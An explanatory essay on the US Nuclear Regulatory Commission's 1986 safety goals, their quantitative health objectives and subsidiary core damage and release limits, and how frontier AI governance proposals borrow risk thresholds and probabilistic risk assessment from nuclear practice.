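# The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 Safety Goals as a Template for Frontier AI Risk Thresholds

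## What the 1986 policy statement says

In August 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants, published a policy statement on how much risk those plants may add to the lives of people nearby. It contains two qualitative statements of acceptable risk, called safety goals, and two numerical limits for judging whether plants meet them, called quantitative health objectives. Each limit is 0.1 percent of a risk that people already face. Writers on AI governance have since looked to the statement as a model for setting risk thresholds for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a society or a company will accept.

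### Adequate protection

The safety goals are separate from the legal test that a plant has to pass, which dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the Act, the regulator must find, before a plant runs, that it will give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define the phrase and left its meaning to the Atomic Energy Commission and, from 1974, to that body's successor, the NRC. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*, a 1961 dispute over a construction permit, the U.S. Supreme Court read the Act as a sequence in which a company gets a permit to build, builds, and then applies for a licence to operate, which the regulator may grant only after a positive finding on safety.

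The D.C. Circuit gave a fuller judicial account a year after the safety goals, in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The case concerned backfits, which are changes that the NRC orders at plants it has already licensed. The court found two tiers in the Act. The NRC must secure adequate protection regardless of cost, both when it defines that standard and when it applies it to a particular plant. The agency may also order improvements beyond that level, and there it may weigh cost, even by strict cost-benefit analysis. The court struck down the NRC's backfit rule because the agency had read it as letting cost into the definition of adequate protection. It added that adequate protection almost certainly does not mean zero risk. Judge Williams, one of the three judges, agreed about the upper tier but declined to join the long passage on the lower one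 because the parties did not dispute it.

So a plant can provide adequate protection and still pose some risk, and the law sets no figure for how much. In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it complies with the agency's regulations. Those regulations grew out of engineering rules. Designers took a set of severe hypothetical accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and built in several layers of protection, an approach known as defence in depth. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators in those years never directly addressed the question "how safe is safe enough?" or quantified the risk they were accepting.

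### Probabilistic risk assessment

To put a figure on that risk, regulators needed a way of estimating it. Probabilistic risk assessment means listing the sequences of events that lead to harm and giving each a frequency and a consequence. Take an invented plant that loses its connection to the electricity grid once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Suppose that its backup generators fail on one such occasion in 1,000. The two together have a frequency of

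0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 per year,

which is 5 in 100,000, or once in 20,000 years. If the cooling pumps then stop and the fuel overheats, the analyst has the frequency of one route to a damaged core. Burst pipes, fires and earthquakes get the same treatment, and the analyst adds up the results. Getting from damaged fuel to deaths takes more factors of the same kind, among them the chance that the containment building fails and the dose that people downwind would then receive.

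Multiplying the probabilities is easier than knowing whether 0.001 is the right one for generators just after the grid has gone down. A flood that takes out the power lines may disable the generators too, and then their true probability of failure is far higher than routine tests suggest. The total also leaves out any sequence that nobody thought of.

The *Reactor Safety Study* of October 1975, usually called WASH-1400, brought the method to American reactors. According to the NRC history, there was no way before it to quantify the safety of light-water reactors, the standard American type, which are cooled by ordinary water. Numerical criteria had been proposed before there was a way to check whether reactors met them. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested in 1967 that regulators set an acceptable frequency for accidents based on how much radioactive iodine they release.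 Atomic Energy Commission staff proposed in 1973 that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In 1976 the NRC's expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards offered Congress the same figure as an interim criterion, defining a serious accident as one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

### From Three Mile Island to the final text

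The March 1979 accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania turned these suggestions into a programme. In May the advisory committee urged the NRC to consider quantitative safety goals, while conceding that engineering judgement would often remain the main or only basis for a decision. Two investigations of the accident, one by a presidential commission and one by a special inquiry group within the NRC, told the agency to state its safety objectives more clearly. Both also recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, according to an NRC policy notice in the Federal Register (1995). *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a paper from the NRC's chief of staff operations to the commissioners, traced the 1986 statement to the presidential commission's recommendations.

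The advisory committee produced the first trial goals in October 1980, and they were much more elaborate than those the NRC later adopted. The committee set two levels for reactor damage, for the risk to the most exposed individual and for the risk to society as a whole. The higher level was a ceiling above which regulators should not accept a plant, and the lower was a goal to aim for. The societal figures came from a comparison with coal plants, whose pollution kills an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, the committee set a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths, the bottom of the coal range, and a goal of 2. Its limits for early deaths were five times lower, and it gave extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once. Even a plant that met every limit would have needed further improvements wherever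 these cost less than $1 million per delayed cancer death averted, or $5 million per early death averted.

The NRC held two public workshops in 1981, issued a draft for comment in February 1982, and in 1983 adopted a revised version for a two-year trial. During the trial, the staff could not use the goals in licensing, but they did check whether the goals would have supported a few past decisions. Mostly they would have, but the results depended on how the staff applied the goals and interpreted the uncertainties, so they are weak evidence that the goals would have changed or improved anything.

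Each round of revision left the text leaner, except that the cancer limit came to cover a smaller and more exposed group of people.

| | Draft, 1982 | Trial version, 1983 | Final statement, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk of prompt death | 0.1 percent, within 1 mile | 0.1 percent, within 1 mile | 0.1 percent, within 1 mile |
| Added risk of cancer death | 0.1 percent, within 50 miles | 0.1 percent, within 50 miles | 0.1 percent, within 10 miles |
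| Large-scale core melt | Under 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Under 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | No numerical limit |
| Value of avoiding radiation dose | $1,000 per person-rem, for going beyond the limits | $1,000 per person-rem, mainly for plants that miss a limit | No figure |
| Societal risk "as low as reasonably achievable" | Yes | No | No |

(A person-rem is a unit of collective dose: one rem of radiation to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten.)

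Early in 1986 the NRC staff advised against stating the health objectives as separate expectations, but the advisory committee objected and the commissioners kept them. The commissioners did not keep the limit on core melt. In its place, the final text includes a statement that the NRC intends to seek reasonable assurance that no severe core damage accident happens at a US plant. It also includes a guideline of one large radioactive release per million reactor-years, which the commissioners proposed for the staff to examine further.

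### The goals and the health objectives

The two safety goals kept their 1983 wording. Under the individual goal, the public should have enough protection from the operation of nuclear plants that "individuals bear no significant additional risk to life and health". Under the societal goal, the risks to life and health from nuclear power should be "comparable to or less than" those of viable competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other societal risks. Members of the advisory committee had disagreed over the phrase "comparable to or less than", and some wanted only "less than".

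No risk assessment can show that a plant meets these goals until somebody decides what counts as significant. The quantitative health objectives settle that for two kinds of death:

- **Prompt deaths.** For an average individual in the vicinity of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the total risk of prompt death from the other accidents that Americans generally face.
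- **Cancer deaths.** For the population in the area near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1 percent of the total risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Prompt deaths are those that follow soon after a very large dose. The "vicinity" is the area within 1 mile of the site boundary, where calculations of major accidents show the greatest risk of prompt death. The average individual is average in age, other risk factors, and where they live within that mile. This test is less strict than the advisory committee's 1980 test, which used the most exposed person. If nobody lives within the mile, the analyst assumes that somebody lives 1 mile from the boundary, so a plant does not pass just because the area is empty.

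For cancer, the area runs to 10 miles from the plant. The change from 50 miles may look like a loosening, since it takes most of the surrounding population out of the calculation, but its effect is the opposite. The objective limits an average risk, and a circle of 50 miles has 25 times the area of a circle of 10. Counting the many people who live far out, and who would receive little radiation, pulls the average down and makes the limit easier to meet. The commissioners' stated reason was that the bulk of significant exposures would fall within 10 miles. When the advisory committee backed the change in 1985, it also pointed out that the cancer limit is really a limit on individual risk, because it does not depend on how many people the accident would affect. (The related complaint about population density, that the objectives are the same for a crowded site as for a remote one, goes back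 to 1986 as well.)

The arithmetic is short. In round figures for the period, an American's chance of dying in an accident was 5 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of dying of cancer was 2 in 1,000 a year. Taking 0.1 percent of each gives the limits:

- prompt deaths: 0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0000005, or 5 in 10 million a year;
- cancer deaths: 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million a year.

Suppose that 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and 100,000 within 10 miles. A plant exactly at both limits would cause, on average, one prompt death every 2,000 years among those within a mile and one cancer death every five years among those within 10 miles, who would also suffer some 200 cancer deaths a year from all other causes. Epidemiologists could not detect so small an increase. Most of the accident deaths would come in very rare disasters, separated by long periods with none. Only a calculation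 can therefore show whether a plant meets the objectives.

It therefore matters which result of the calculation is used, and the commissioners chose the mean. Suppose that analysts think the true frequency of some accident is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million a year. The middle value is 1 in 100,000. The mean is about 3.7 in 100,000, nearly four times higher, because the most pessimistic possibility accounts for most of the sum. Using the mean therefore makes some allowance for uncertainty, but the commissioners acknowledged that this allowance is limited, since it covers only the doubts that analysts have included in their distributions. There was little experience of severe accidents, and analysts poorly understood much of what the estimates depended on, including how a melting core behaves, how much radioactive material escapes from it and what loads a containment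 building can take. The commissioners asked the staff to study both the width of the ranges and the physical processes behind the widest uncertainties.

### Why 0.1 percent

The commissioners justified the ratio partly on the grounds that an added risk of 0.1 percent is low enough that people who live or work near a plant could be expected to have "no special concern" about being close to it. They thought the figure reflected both safety goals, but added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be a significant addition.

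Commissioner Frederick Bernthal, who concurred in the statement but added separate views, objected that the figure was arbitrary. That narrow objection is hard to dispute, because the argument from "no special concern" supports a small number but would support 0.05 or 0.2 percent equally well. Earlier proposals had also differed. The two health objectives together allow an added risk of 2.5 in a million a year. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, had proposed 10 in a million for the most exposed person. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, would have set the upper bound at 100 in a million, roughly the level of risk people accept in routine living, with a design target at least a thousand times lower to allow for error in the estimates.

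The caveat does weaken the objection, though. The commissioners picked a level that they were confident was below the point at which added risk becomes significant. They did not claim to have found that point, and many other numbers would have worked. Meeting the limit is therefore good evidence that a plant adds no significant risk, but missing it by a factor of two is very little evidence either way.

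### Aiming points

A limit of that sort would make a poor pass mark, and the commissioners did not use it as one. They described the health objectives as "aiming points". Plant owners still have to comply with every regulation, whatever their risk estimates show, and the goals are not to be the sole basis for a licensing decision. If a comparison with the goals turns up something relevant to a particular licence, the NRC may treat it as one factor. The commissioners wanted engineering arguments alongside the probabilities, and they kept defence in depth because the estimates might be wrong. (Some dangers never entered the estimates: the 1983 version had already set sabotage aside as something nobody could measure.)

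According to the commissioners, the goals were meant for judging the regulations. The advisory committee explained this idea most clearly in 1989. It said that a plant's compliance with the regulations is presumptive evidence that the plant adequately protects the public, and that the regulations themselves should be judged by whether the whole population of plants built and run under them meets the safety goals. As the committee understood it, the NRC staff of the time saw the goals more loosely, as an aspiration that the agency would seek but might not reach.

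In 1990 the commissioners accepted part of this. They told the staff that adequate protection is a case-by-case finding about a particular plant on a particular site, whereas the safety goals apply generically and should not decide specific licences. They declined to define adequate protection in general terms or to tie it formally to the goals. The goals have mostly been used in the upper of the two tiers that the D.C. Circuit described, where the NRC considers improvements beyond adequate protection and may take cost into account. Travers made the same distinction in 2001, saying that the statement was not a regulation but shaped regulatory actions, mainly through the guidelines that the staff use to analyse backfits.

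White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a paper for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, found that the NRC had consistently used the health objectives and the measures derived from them to inform decisions, never as requirements. In March 2023, the agency's staff sent the commissioners a draft rule for advanced reactors that would have required applicants to demonstrate that they met the health objectives. The commissioners rejected that provision. Commissioner David Wright voted to let each applicant propose its own risk measure, which could be the health objectives or something else.

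## From health goals to limits on core damage and release

Checking a plant against the health objectives requires estimating the deaths that a release of radioactive material would cause downwind. That estimate depends on the weather, where people live and how quickly they leave, which adds to the error from earlier steps. Regulators therefore usually stop earlier and compare the frequency of core damage or of a release with its own limit, called a subsidiary objective. These frequencies are easier to estimate than deaths, and regulators set each limit so that a plant that meets it will also meet the health objectives.

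### Four levels

In January 1987 the NRC staff proposed a plan for putting the safety goals into practice, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found it unsuitable. In May the committee proposed its own plan, which arranged the goals in four levels. The commissioners backed the idea that November, and the staff proposed a version of it in 1989, according to the NRC history.

| Level | What it covers | Figure | Standing |
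|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two safety goals | None | In the 1986 statement |
| 2 | Prompt deaths and cancer deaths | 0.1 percent of existing risk | In the 1986 statement |
| 3 | Large releases of radioactive material | 1 in a million per reactor-year | In the 1986 statement, but only as a proposal for study |
| 4 | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Benchmark from 1990, not in the 1986 statement |

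The commissioners removed the core damage figure from the final text of the 1986 statement, so writers who cite the statement for it are mistaken. The figure got its standing in June 1990, when the commissioners told the staff that a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year seemed "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations that aim to prevent accidents. In the same memorandum, they said that the lower levels need not go into the policy statement and that the staff should not impose them as requirements.

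The committee had also wanted an objective for how well the owner runs the plant, because the risk models of the time mostly described the plant's design. The commissioners agreed that operation is vital to safety. They did not think anyone could quantify it like the other objectives, and told the staff to treat it as a major source of uncertainty.

### Containment

Core damage need not harm anyone outside the plant. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, and the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. A limit on core damage alone would not credit designers for a strong containment or give them a reason to build one. Commissioner James Asselstine, who concurred in the 1986 statement but added separate views, had proposed that containment should fail in fewer than 1 in 100 severe core damage accidents. In 1987 the advisory committee recommended a looser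 limit of less than a 1 in 10 chance of a large release, for core melt accidents taken as a whole.

In 1990 the commissioners accepted a containment failure probability of 0.1 for the next generation of light-water reactors, provided it did not discourage designers from preventing accidents. It could do so because preventing milder accidents can raise this probability. A hypothetical plant that would suffer ten core damage accidents in 100,000 years of operation, one of which would break through the containment, has a containment failure probability of 0.1. If engineers prevent five of the milder accidents, one of the remaining five still breaks through, so the probability doubles to 0.2 even though the plant is safer. The commissioners also let designers propose an engineering test in place of the probability. In 1993 they approved a test to use alongside the probability for designs that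 rely on passive safety systems. Under this test, the containment should stay leak-tight for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accidents.

The figures at the different levels were inconsistent. If core damage occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years and the containment fails in one of every ten such accidents, a large release occurs once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the level-three guideline allowed. A plant at the core damage limit could meet the guideline only if its containment failed in no more than one of every 100 accidents, which was Asselstine's figure.

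### Why the NRC gave up on "large release"

The 1986 guideline gave a frequency for large releases without saying how large they had to be. In 1989 the staff suggested counting any release that could cause an early death outside the plant. The commissioners wanted a definition that described the release alone, whatever the site, so the staff proposed to work out the amount of radioactivity that could cause at least one prompt death at a representative site. When the commissioners approved this approach in 1991, they told the staff to keep in mind the advisory committee's tests for a good subsidiary objective. It should:

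- be consistent with the level above;
- not be so conservative that it amounts to a new policy;
- simplify the level above;
- give a basis for ensuring that plants meet the aims of the safety goal policy;
- apply broadly across plants;
- make sense to the public;
- fit the way analysts currently do probabilistic risk assessment.

The large release guideline failed the second test. In 1990 the commissioners had believed that it was at most ten times stricter than the health objectives. In 1993 the staff reported that, at a frequency of one in a million a year, it would be several orders of magnitude stricter however a large release was defined. For example, suppose a release is just large enough to kill one of the 1,000 people who live within a mile of the plant, so their average chance of dying in it is 1 in 1,000. If such releases happen once in a million years, they add a risk of one in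 a billion a year, which is 500 times below the limit for prompt deaths.

The advisory committee agreed that the staff should stop working on the definition. It reasoned that a definition would either replace the existing goals or, if the staff made it consistent with the health objectives, add nothing to them. It thought the limits on core damage and containment failure already served the same purpose, with the added advantage of treating prevention and mitigation separately. The commissioners ended the work in June 1993.

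### Large early release frequency

The replacement, large early release frequency, came from industry, in a guide the Electric Power Research Institute published in 1995. By then, most plant owners had carried out a probabilistic risk assessment in response to the NRC's 1988 request that every owner look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. They now had estimates for their own plants and wanted to use them. The NRC staff later defined a large early release as a significant, unmitigated release that comes before people close to the plant can effectively evacuate, so that it could cause prompt health effects. Timing matters because people who have already left will not receive a dose large enough to kill them promptly.

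In 1997 the staff proposed a guideline of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The link to the health objective for prompt deaths takes one multiplication. The frequency of large early releases, times the chance that an average person within a mile dies if one happens, must not exceed 5 in 10 million a year:

0.00001 × chance of death ≤ 0.0000005,

so the chance of death may be at most 0.05, or 5 percent.

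NRC analysts worked in the other direction in a 2007 feasibility study known as NUREG-1860, whose derivation White has reworked. They took the chance of death from a detailed risk assessment of the Surry plant in Virginia, choosing an early and large containment failure for which the figure was 3 percent. Dividing the health objective by it gives

0.0000005 ÷ 0.03 = 0.0000167,

or 1.67 in 100,000, which they rounded down to 1 in 100,000. A plant exactly at the rounded limit would expose its neighbours to 3 in 10 million a year, or 60 percent of what the health objective allows.

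White's complaint is that the derivation treats one accident as if it accounted for all the risk. At Surry, the release behind the 3 percent figure contributed only 8 percent of the risk of prompt death, and another release had a slightly higher chance of killing, 3.4 percent. Using the higher figure would change little, since the limit would come out at about 1.5 in 100,000, still above the rounded value. The larger point is how much room the limit leaves. White's figures for all the releases at Surry add up to a risk of about 1.6 in 100 million a year, some 30 times below the health objective. Yet the seven releases that contributed most had a combined frequency of about 1.3 in a million. If all seven counted as large, Surry would have missed the abandoned guideline. (The gap is smaller for the worst releases. At a 3 percent chance of death, one release in a million years is about 17 times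 stricter than the health objective, which is well short of "several orders of magnitude".)

The margin shrinks where several reactors share a site. Four reactors at the limit, each with a 3 percent chance that a release would kill a given neighbour, would together expose neighbours to a 12 in 10 million risk of death a year, more than twice the health objective. The NRC feasibility study noted that analysts had traditionally calculated risk one reactor at a time, even at sites with several, and proposed that the risks from all future reactors on a site be counted together.

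The core damage limit serves the same purpose for cancer. A plant at the limit of 1 in 10,000 meets the cancer objective of two in a million as long as core damage gives the average person within 10 miles no more than a 2 percent chance of dying from a resulting cancer. The staff had concluded in 1989 that the objective for prompt deaths was the stricter of the two.

### Risk-informed regulation

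Plant owners mostly encounter these numbers when they want to make a change, such as testing a pump less often than their licence requires. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first drafted in 1997, sets out how much added risk the agency will normally consider accepting.

| Increase per reactor-year | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| The NRC will normally consider the change | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million |
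| The NRC will consider it if the plant's total is under the limit | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 (total under 1 in 10,000) | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million (total under 1 in 100,000) |
| The NRC will not normally consider it | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million |

The staff expect the owner of a plant above either total to propose changes that lower the risk or leave it unchanged. The old large release guideline remains here in a weaker form, since the staff meant plants with a large early release frequency between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to get extra management attention.

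Besides showing that the increase in risk is small enough, the owner must comply with the regulations or ask for an exemption, preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change. In this approach, called risk-informed regulation, regulators weigh the risk estimate together with engineering rules and margins. A change that made the plant depend on a single valve could fail the defence-in-depth requirement even if the calculated risk barely rose, because the valve might be less reliable than the analyst thinks.

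The NRC also uses these measures when it wants to order an improvement at an existing plant. If the improvement goes beyond what adequate protection requires, the backfit rule allows the order only if the change would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. The staff's 1995 guidelines use the subsidiary objectives to screen for the first condition. A cut in mean core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 a year clearly counts as substantial. Only a plant at or above the benchmark could achieve a cut that large, so at other plants the staff have to judge smaller ones. They give a proposal more weight if the chance of early containment failure after core damage is above 0.1. Proposals that pass this screen then go to cost-benefit analysis.

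In this role, the safety goals limit the regulator. The 1990 memorandum used them to define "how safe is safe enough", which the NRC's feasibility study explained as the level beyond which more regulation is not warranted. An NRC (1998) staff paper pointed out that the policy statement contains no such guidance. The paper also noted that annual averages can hide short periods of much higher risk, such as when operators partly drain the cooling system during a shutdown.

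### Refusals to go further

The commissioners have repeatedly declined to give the numbers more force. In 1990 they noted that a sample of plants appeared to do better than the health objectives required, but judged the estimates too uncertain for licensing standards. Days later they refused to require new designs to meet a stricter core damage limit of 1 in 100,000, though they applauded the industry's own target of the same figure.

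Ten years later the staff tried to update the policy statement. In June 2000 the commissioners agreed that it should include the limits on core damage and large early release and drop the large release guideline. They refused to make preventing severe core damage a safety goal in its own right, and they asked for a sentence saying that the goals are not limits. Travers sent them a text along these lines in January 2001. The commissioners declined to issue it, preferring to wait for a more significant revision once the agency's risk-informed programmes had advanced. That revision has not come, so the figures for core damage and large early release, which matter most in practice, are still only in guidance.

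The statement also still has no goal for land contamination, although the staff had cited Chernobyl as evidence of how badly contamination can harm a society. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, a majority of the advisory committee wanted the NRC to explore changes to its rules on economic damage. In 2013 the commissioners chose to update the cost-benefit guidance instead.

### The dispute over Part 53

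In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any kind of reactor, and the agency placed them in a new Part 53 of its regulations. The subsidiary objectives were poorly suited to such rules. "Core damage" is hard to define for a molten salt reactor, where the fuel may already be liquid. White adds that the release figures assume a reactor like Surry, with a thermal power of 2,441 megawatts, whereas a 5-megawatt microreactor holds far less radioactive material.

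The health objectives do not depend on the type of reactor, and the staff returned to them. The 2007 feasibility study had already proposed requiring new designs to meet them, while acknowledging that this departed from the 1990 guidance. In 2020 the NRC endorsed a voluntary industry method in which designers compare their plant's total risk with both objectives. The draft rule of March 2023 would have required such a demonstration.

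The best argument for a binding number is that Part 53 has fewer detailed requirements than the older rules, so it needs another source of assurance. Commissioner Crowell observed that the older rules need no measure of total risk because their detailed requirements together make the safety case. He nevertheless wanted a more general measure than the health objectives, as did the chair, Hanson, who thought that making the objectives the exclusive standard could be "unnecessarily inflexible". Commissioner Caputo wanted to keep them outside the rule, as a gauge of safety significance. White, whose organisation had lobbied for more flexible rules, objected that the draft would in effect force every applicant to produce a detailed probabilistic risk assessment.

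The commissioners voted unanimously against the provision, and in March 2024 they told the staff to require a "comprehensive plant risk metric" instead. This metric would approximate a plant's total risk and be one part of a larger set of requirements.

Public commenters objected to the revised draft for opposing reasons. Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies called the new requirement a "back-door" attempt to restore the health objectives. Another commenter wanted the objectives back in the rule because they put human health ahead of efficiency. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had brought the 1987 backfit case, said the requirement was subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones.

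The final rule of March 2026 kept the flexible version. Applicants must show an appropriate level of safety using comprehensive risk metrics "acceptable to the NRC", according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The NRC (2026) replied to comments that the health objectives are one acceptable approach, and that applicants need not use them or even the two safety goals above them. Limits on core damage and large early release are another option where they make sense. The agency rejected the Union of Concerned Scientists' criticism, saying that the rule was clear enough to ensure comparable safety. But it left specific methods to later guidance, so whether new reactors are comparably safe will depend heavily on which metrics the staff accept.

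Risk assessment became more important even though the number did not become binding. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) says that risk assessment mostly complements the older licensing rules, but is central under Part 53 to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies and security. The NRC loosened one requirement in response to comments by allowing other systematic ways of evaluating risk.

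More changes may follow. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In May 2025 the president had also ordered it to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at very small doses. New dose limits for workers or the public would not change the cancer objective, which is a ratio between two risks of death and contains no dose. A new model of harm would affect the objective indirectly, because analysts need such a model to estimate deaths from doses. If they came to treat small doses as harmless, they would estimate fewer cancer deaths from the same accidents at the same plant. The limit would still be 0.1 percent, but plants could release more radioactive material and stay within it.

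## What AI governance writers have taken from nuclear practice

US nuclear regulators mostly work with limits on core damage and radioactive release, because deaths are harder to estimate. Writers on frontier AI face a similar difficulty, because developers can test what a model is able to do, but nobody can estimate well how many people it will harm. Several of these writers have turned to nuclear regulation. They usually draw on nuclear practice in general, and when they cite the safety goals, they cite the 1983 trial version, not the final 1986 statement.

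### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three kinds of threshold that frontier AI policies can use. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safety measures. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for example by requiring that a new system not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points.

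Thresholds that track harm more closely are harder to apply. Developers can forecast training compute early on, but it is a poor indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capability is a better guide, and developers can test for it, but the harm from a capable model also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access, and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold takes all of this into account, but applying it requires a risk estimate that nobody can yet make reliably.

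### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. The procedure runs as follows:

1. **Set the risk threshold.** Ideally a regulator does this, because the public bears much of the harm. The regulator has to choose which harms count, where and over what period, and how much risk to accept. A period of 12 months would suit the business calendar, but would leave out a weapon that takes several years to develop.
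2. **Model the paths to harm.** Analysts trace how an ability could lead to deaths or damage. A complete model would cover every path, but at first they may have to settle for a few important ones.
3. **Find the dangerous level of ability.** This is the level at which the estimated risk would pass the threshold unless the developer added safeguards. It becomes the capability threshold, and the same model of harm helps to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

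Companies were already doing part of this in 2024 by asking which abilities could lead to large-scale harm, but they mostly did not ask how likely that harm was. Koessler and colleagues warn that leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may never get hold of the model or society may improve its defences.

They also want the estimate to inform decisions without determining them. Crossing a risk threshold might oblige a company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have the power to veto the release. Decisions would also draw on expert judgement and principles such as defence in depth. The NRC's risk-informed regulation follows much the same rule, also because the estimates may be wrong. But NRC staff do not profit from the plants they assess, whereas under this proposal a company could itself decide to keep a capability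 threshold that was too lax by its own estimates, if it had good reason to distrust them or thought the benefits large enough.

The idea of using risk thresholds indirectly has a nuclear source. Koessler and colleagues found that companies in most industries compare a risk estimate with a limit before going ahead with an activity. They name US nuclear regulators as an exception, because these regulators use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures to require. As evidence, they quote an NRC web page on the history of its risk-informed programmes, which describes the safety goals as a guide to whether plants in general need new requirements. Their account fairly represents what the commissioners intended, but it is imprecise in calling the measures "adequate", because the NRC has kept the goals separate from the legal standard of adequate protection.

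They cite the 1983 trial version of the goals, so they report that the NRC considers the population within 50 miles of a plant, a radius that the commissioners cut to 10 miles in 1986. They also present the cancer limit as a threshold for societal risk, which they explain as the risk that one event kills a group of people, but the limit concerns the average risk to an individual. These errors do not damage the proposal, which borrows the arrangement and none of the numbers, but they would matter to a regulator who copied the figures, because the 50-mile version of the cancer limit is easier to meet.

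Some of the nuclear practice they describe goes further than the NRC's. Dutch guidance makes the acceptable probability of an accident fall with the square of the number of deaths:

- 10 deaths: 1 in 100,000 a year;
- 100 deaths: 1 in 10 million a year;
- 1,000 deaths: 1 in a billion a year.

In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee wanted to give large accidents extra weight, but the 1986 health objectives don't. The Dutch rule, which does, may be the more useful precedent for anyone worried about AI catastrophes.

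### Turning a risk tolerance into indicators

A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but also needs to know how good those safeguards must be. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out a way to measure both capabilities and safeguards. They start from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. In the long run, they want it expressed as probability multiplied by severity. Until severity can be quantified, they would accept a probability for a described scenario, such as no more than a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

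The developer treats the tolerance as a budget and divides it among the abilities it wants to build. A developer that wants its model to program better, for example, might allot more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks. The developer then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, usually the model's score on a test of some ability, but it can also be something outside the model, such as criminals' growing use of language models. A key control indicator measures the safeguards, for instance how often users get round the model's restrictions or how hard the model would be to steal.

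The two come in pairs. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, needs security at level 3 of a published scale to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. They do not give the arithmetic behind it, but simpler invented numbers show how it could work. Suppose that the developer tolerates a 1 percent chance a year of such damage, and that criminals who stole the model would have a 20 percent chance of causing it. The chance of theft may then be at most

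0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05,

or 5 percent a year. If a more capable model raises the criminals' chance to 50 percent, the developer must improve its security until the chance of theft is 2 percent. NRC analysts did the same kind of division when they derived the limit on large early releases from the health objective for prompt deaths. A developer that cannot reach the required level of control would have to put development on hold until it can.

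The 20 percent figure is crucial, and Campos and colleagues suggest getting such figures from structured surveys of experts. The experts might identify the hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points, and those tasks would become the test. This sensibly gives a test score some real-world meaning, but expert opinion is weaker evidence than the detailed plant assessment behind the NRC's figure for Surry. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to quantify the link between capabilities and risks.

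They cite a 1983 NRC document as a precedent for multiplying probability by severity. The precedent fits poorly because the health objectives limit each person's risk, regardless of how many others die. Neither they nor Koessler and colleagues propose applying the 0.1 percent ratio to AI.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI systems

The nuclear industry also offers a method for producing the estimates, called probabilistic risk assessment. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start with a familiar weakness of the method, which is that it can miss accident sequences nobody thought of. An analyst at a power plant can work through a list of pumps and valves, but a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates. They therefore give assessors a different list, which covers the system's capabilities, its specialist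 knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect.

The assessor imagines each item at the highest level plausible for that system, holds the rest fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. The assessor considers harm both from a system that is very good at something dangerous and from one that makes a serious mistake. Deeper versions of the assessment also cover combinations of items. For example, strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer network might together allow an attack that none of them would allow alone.

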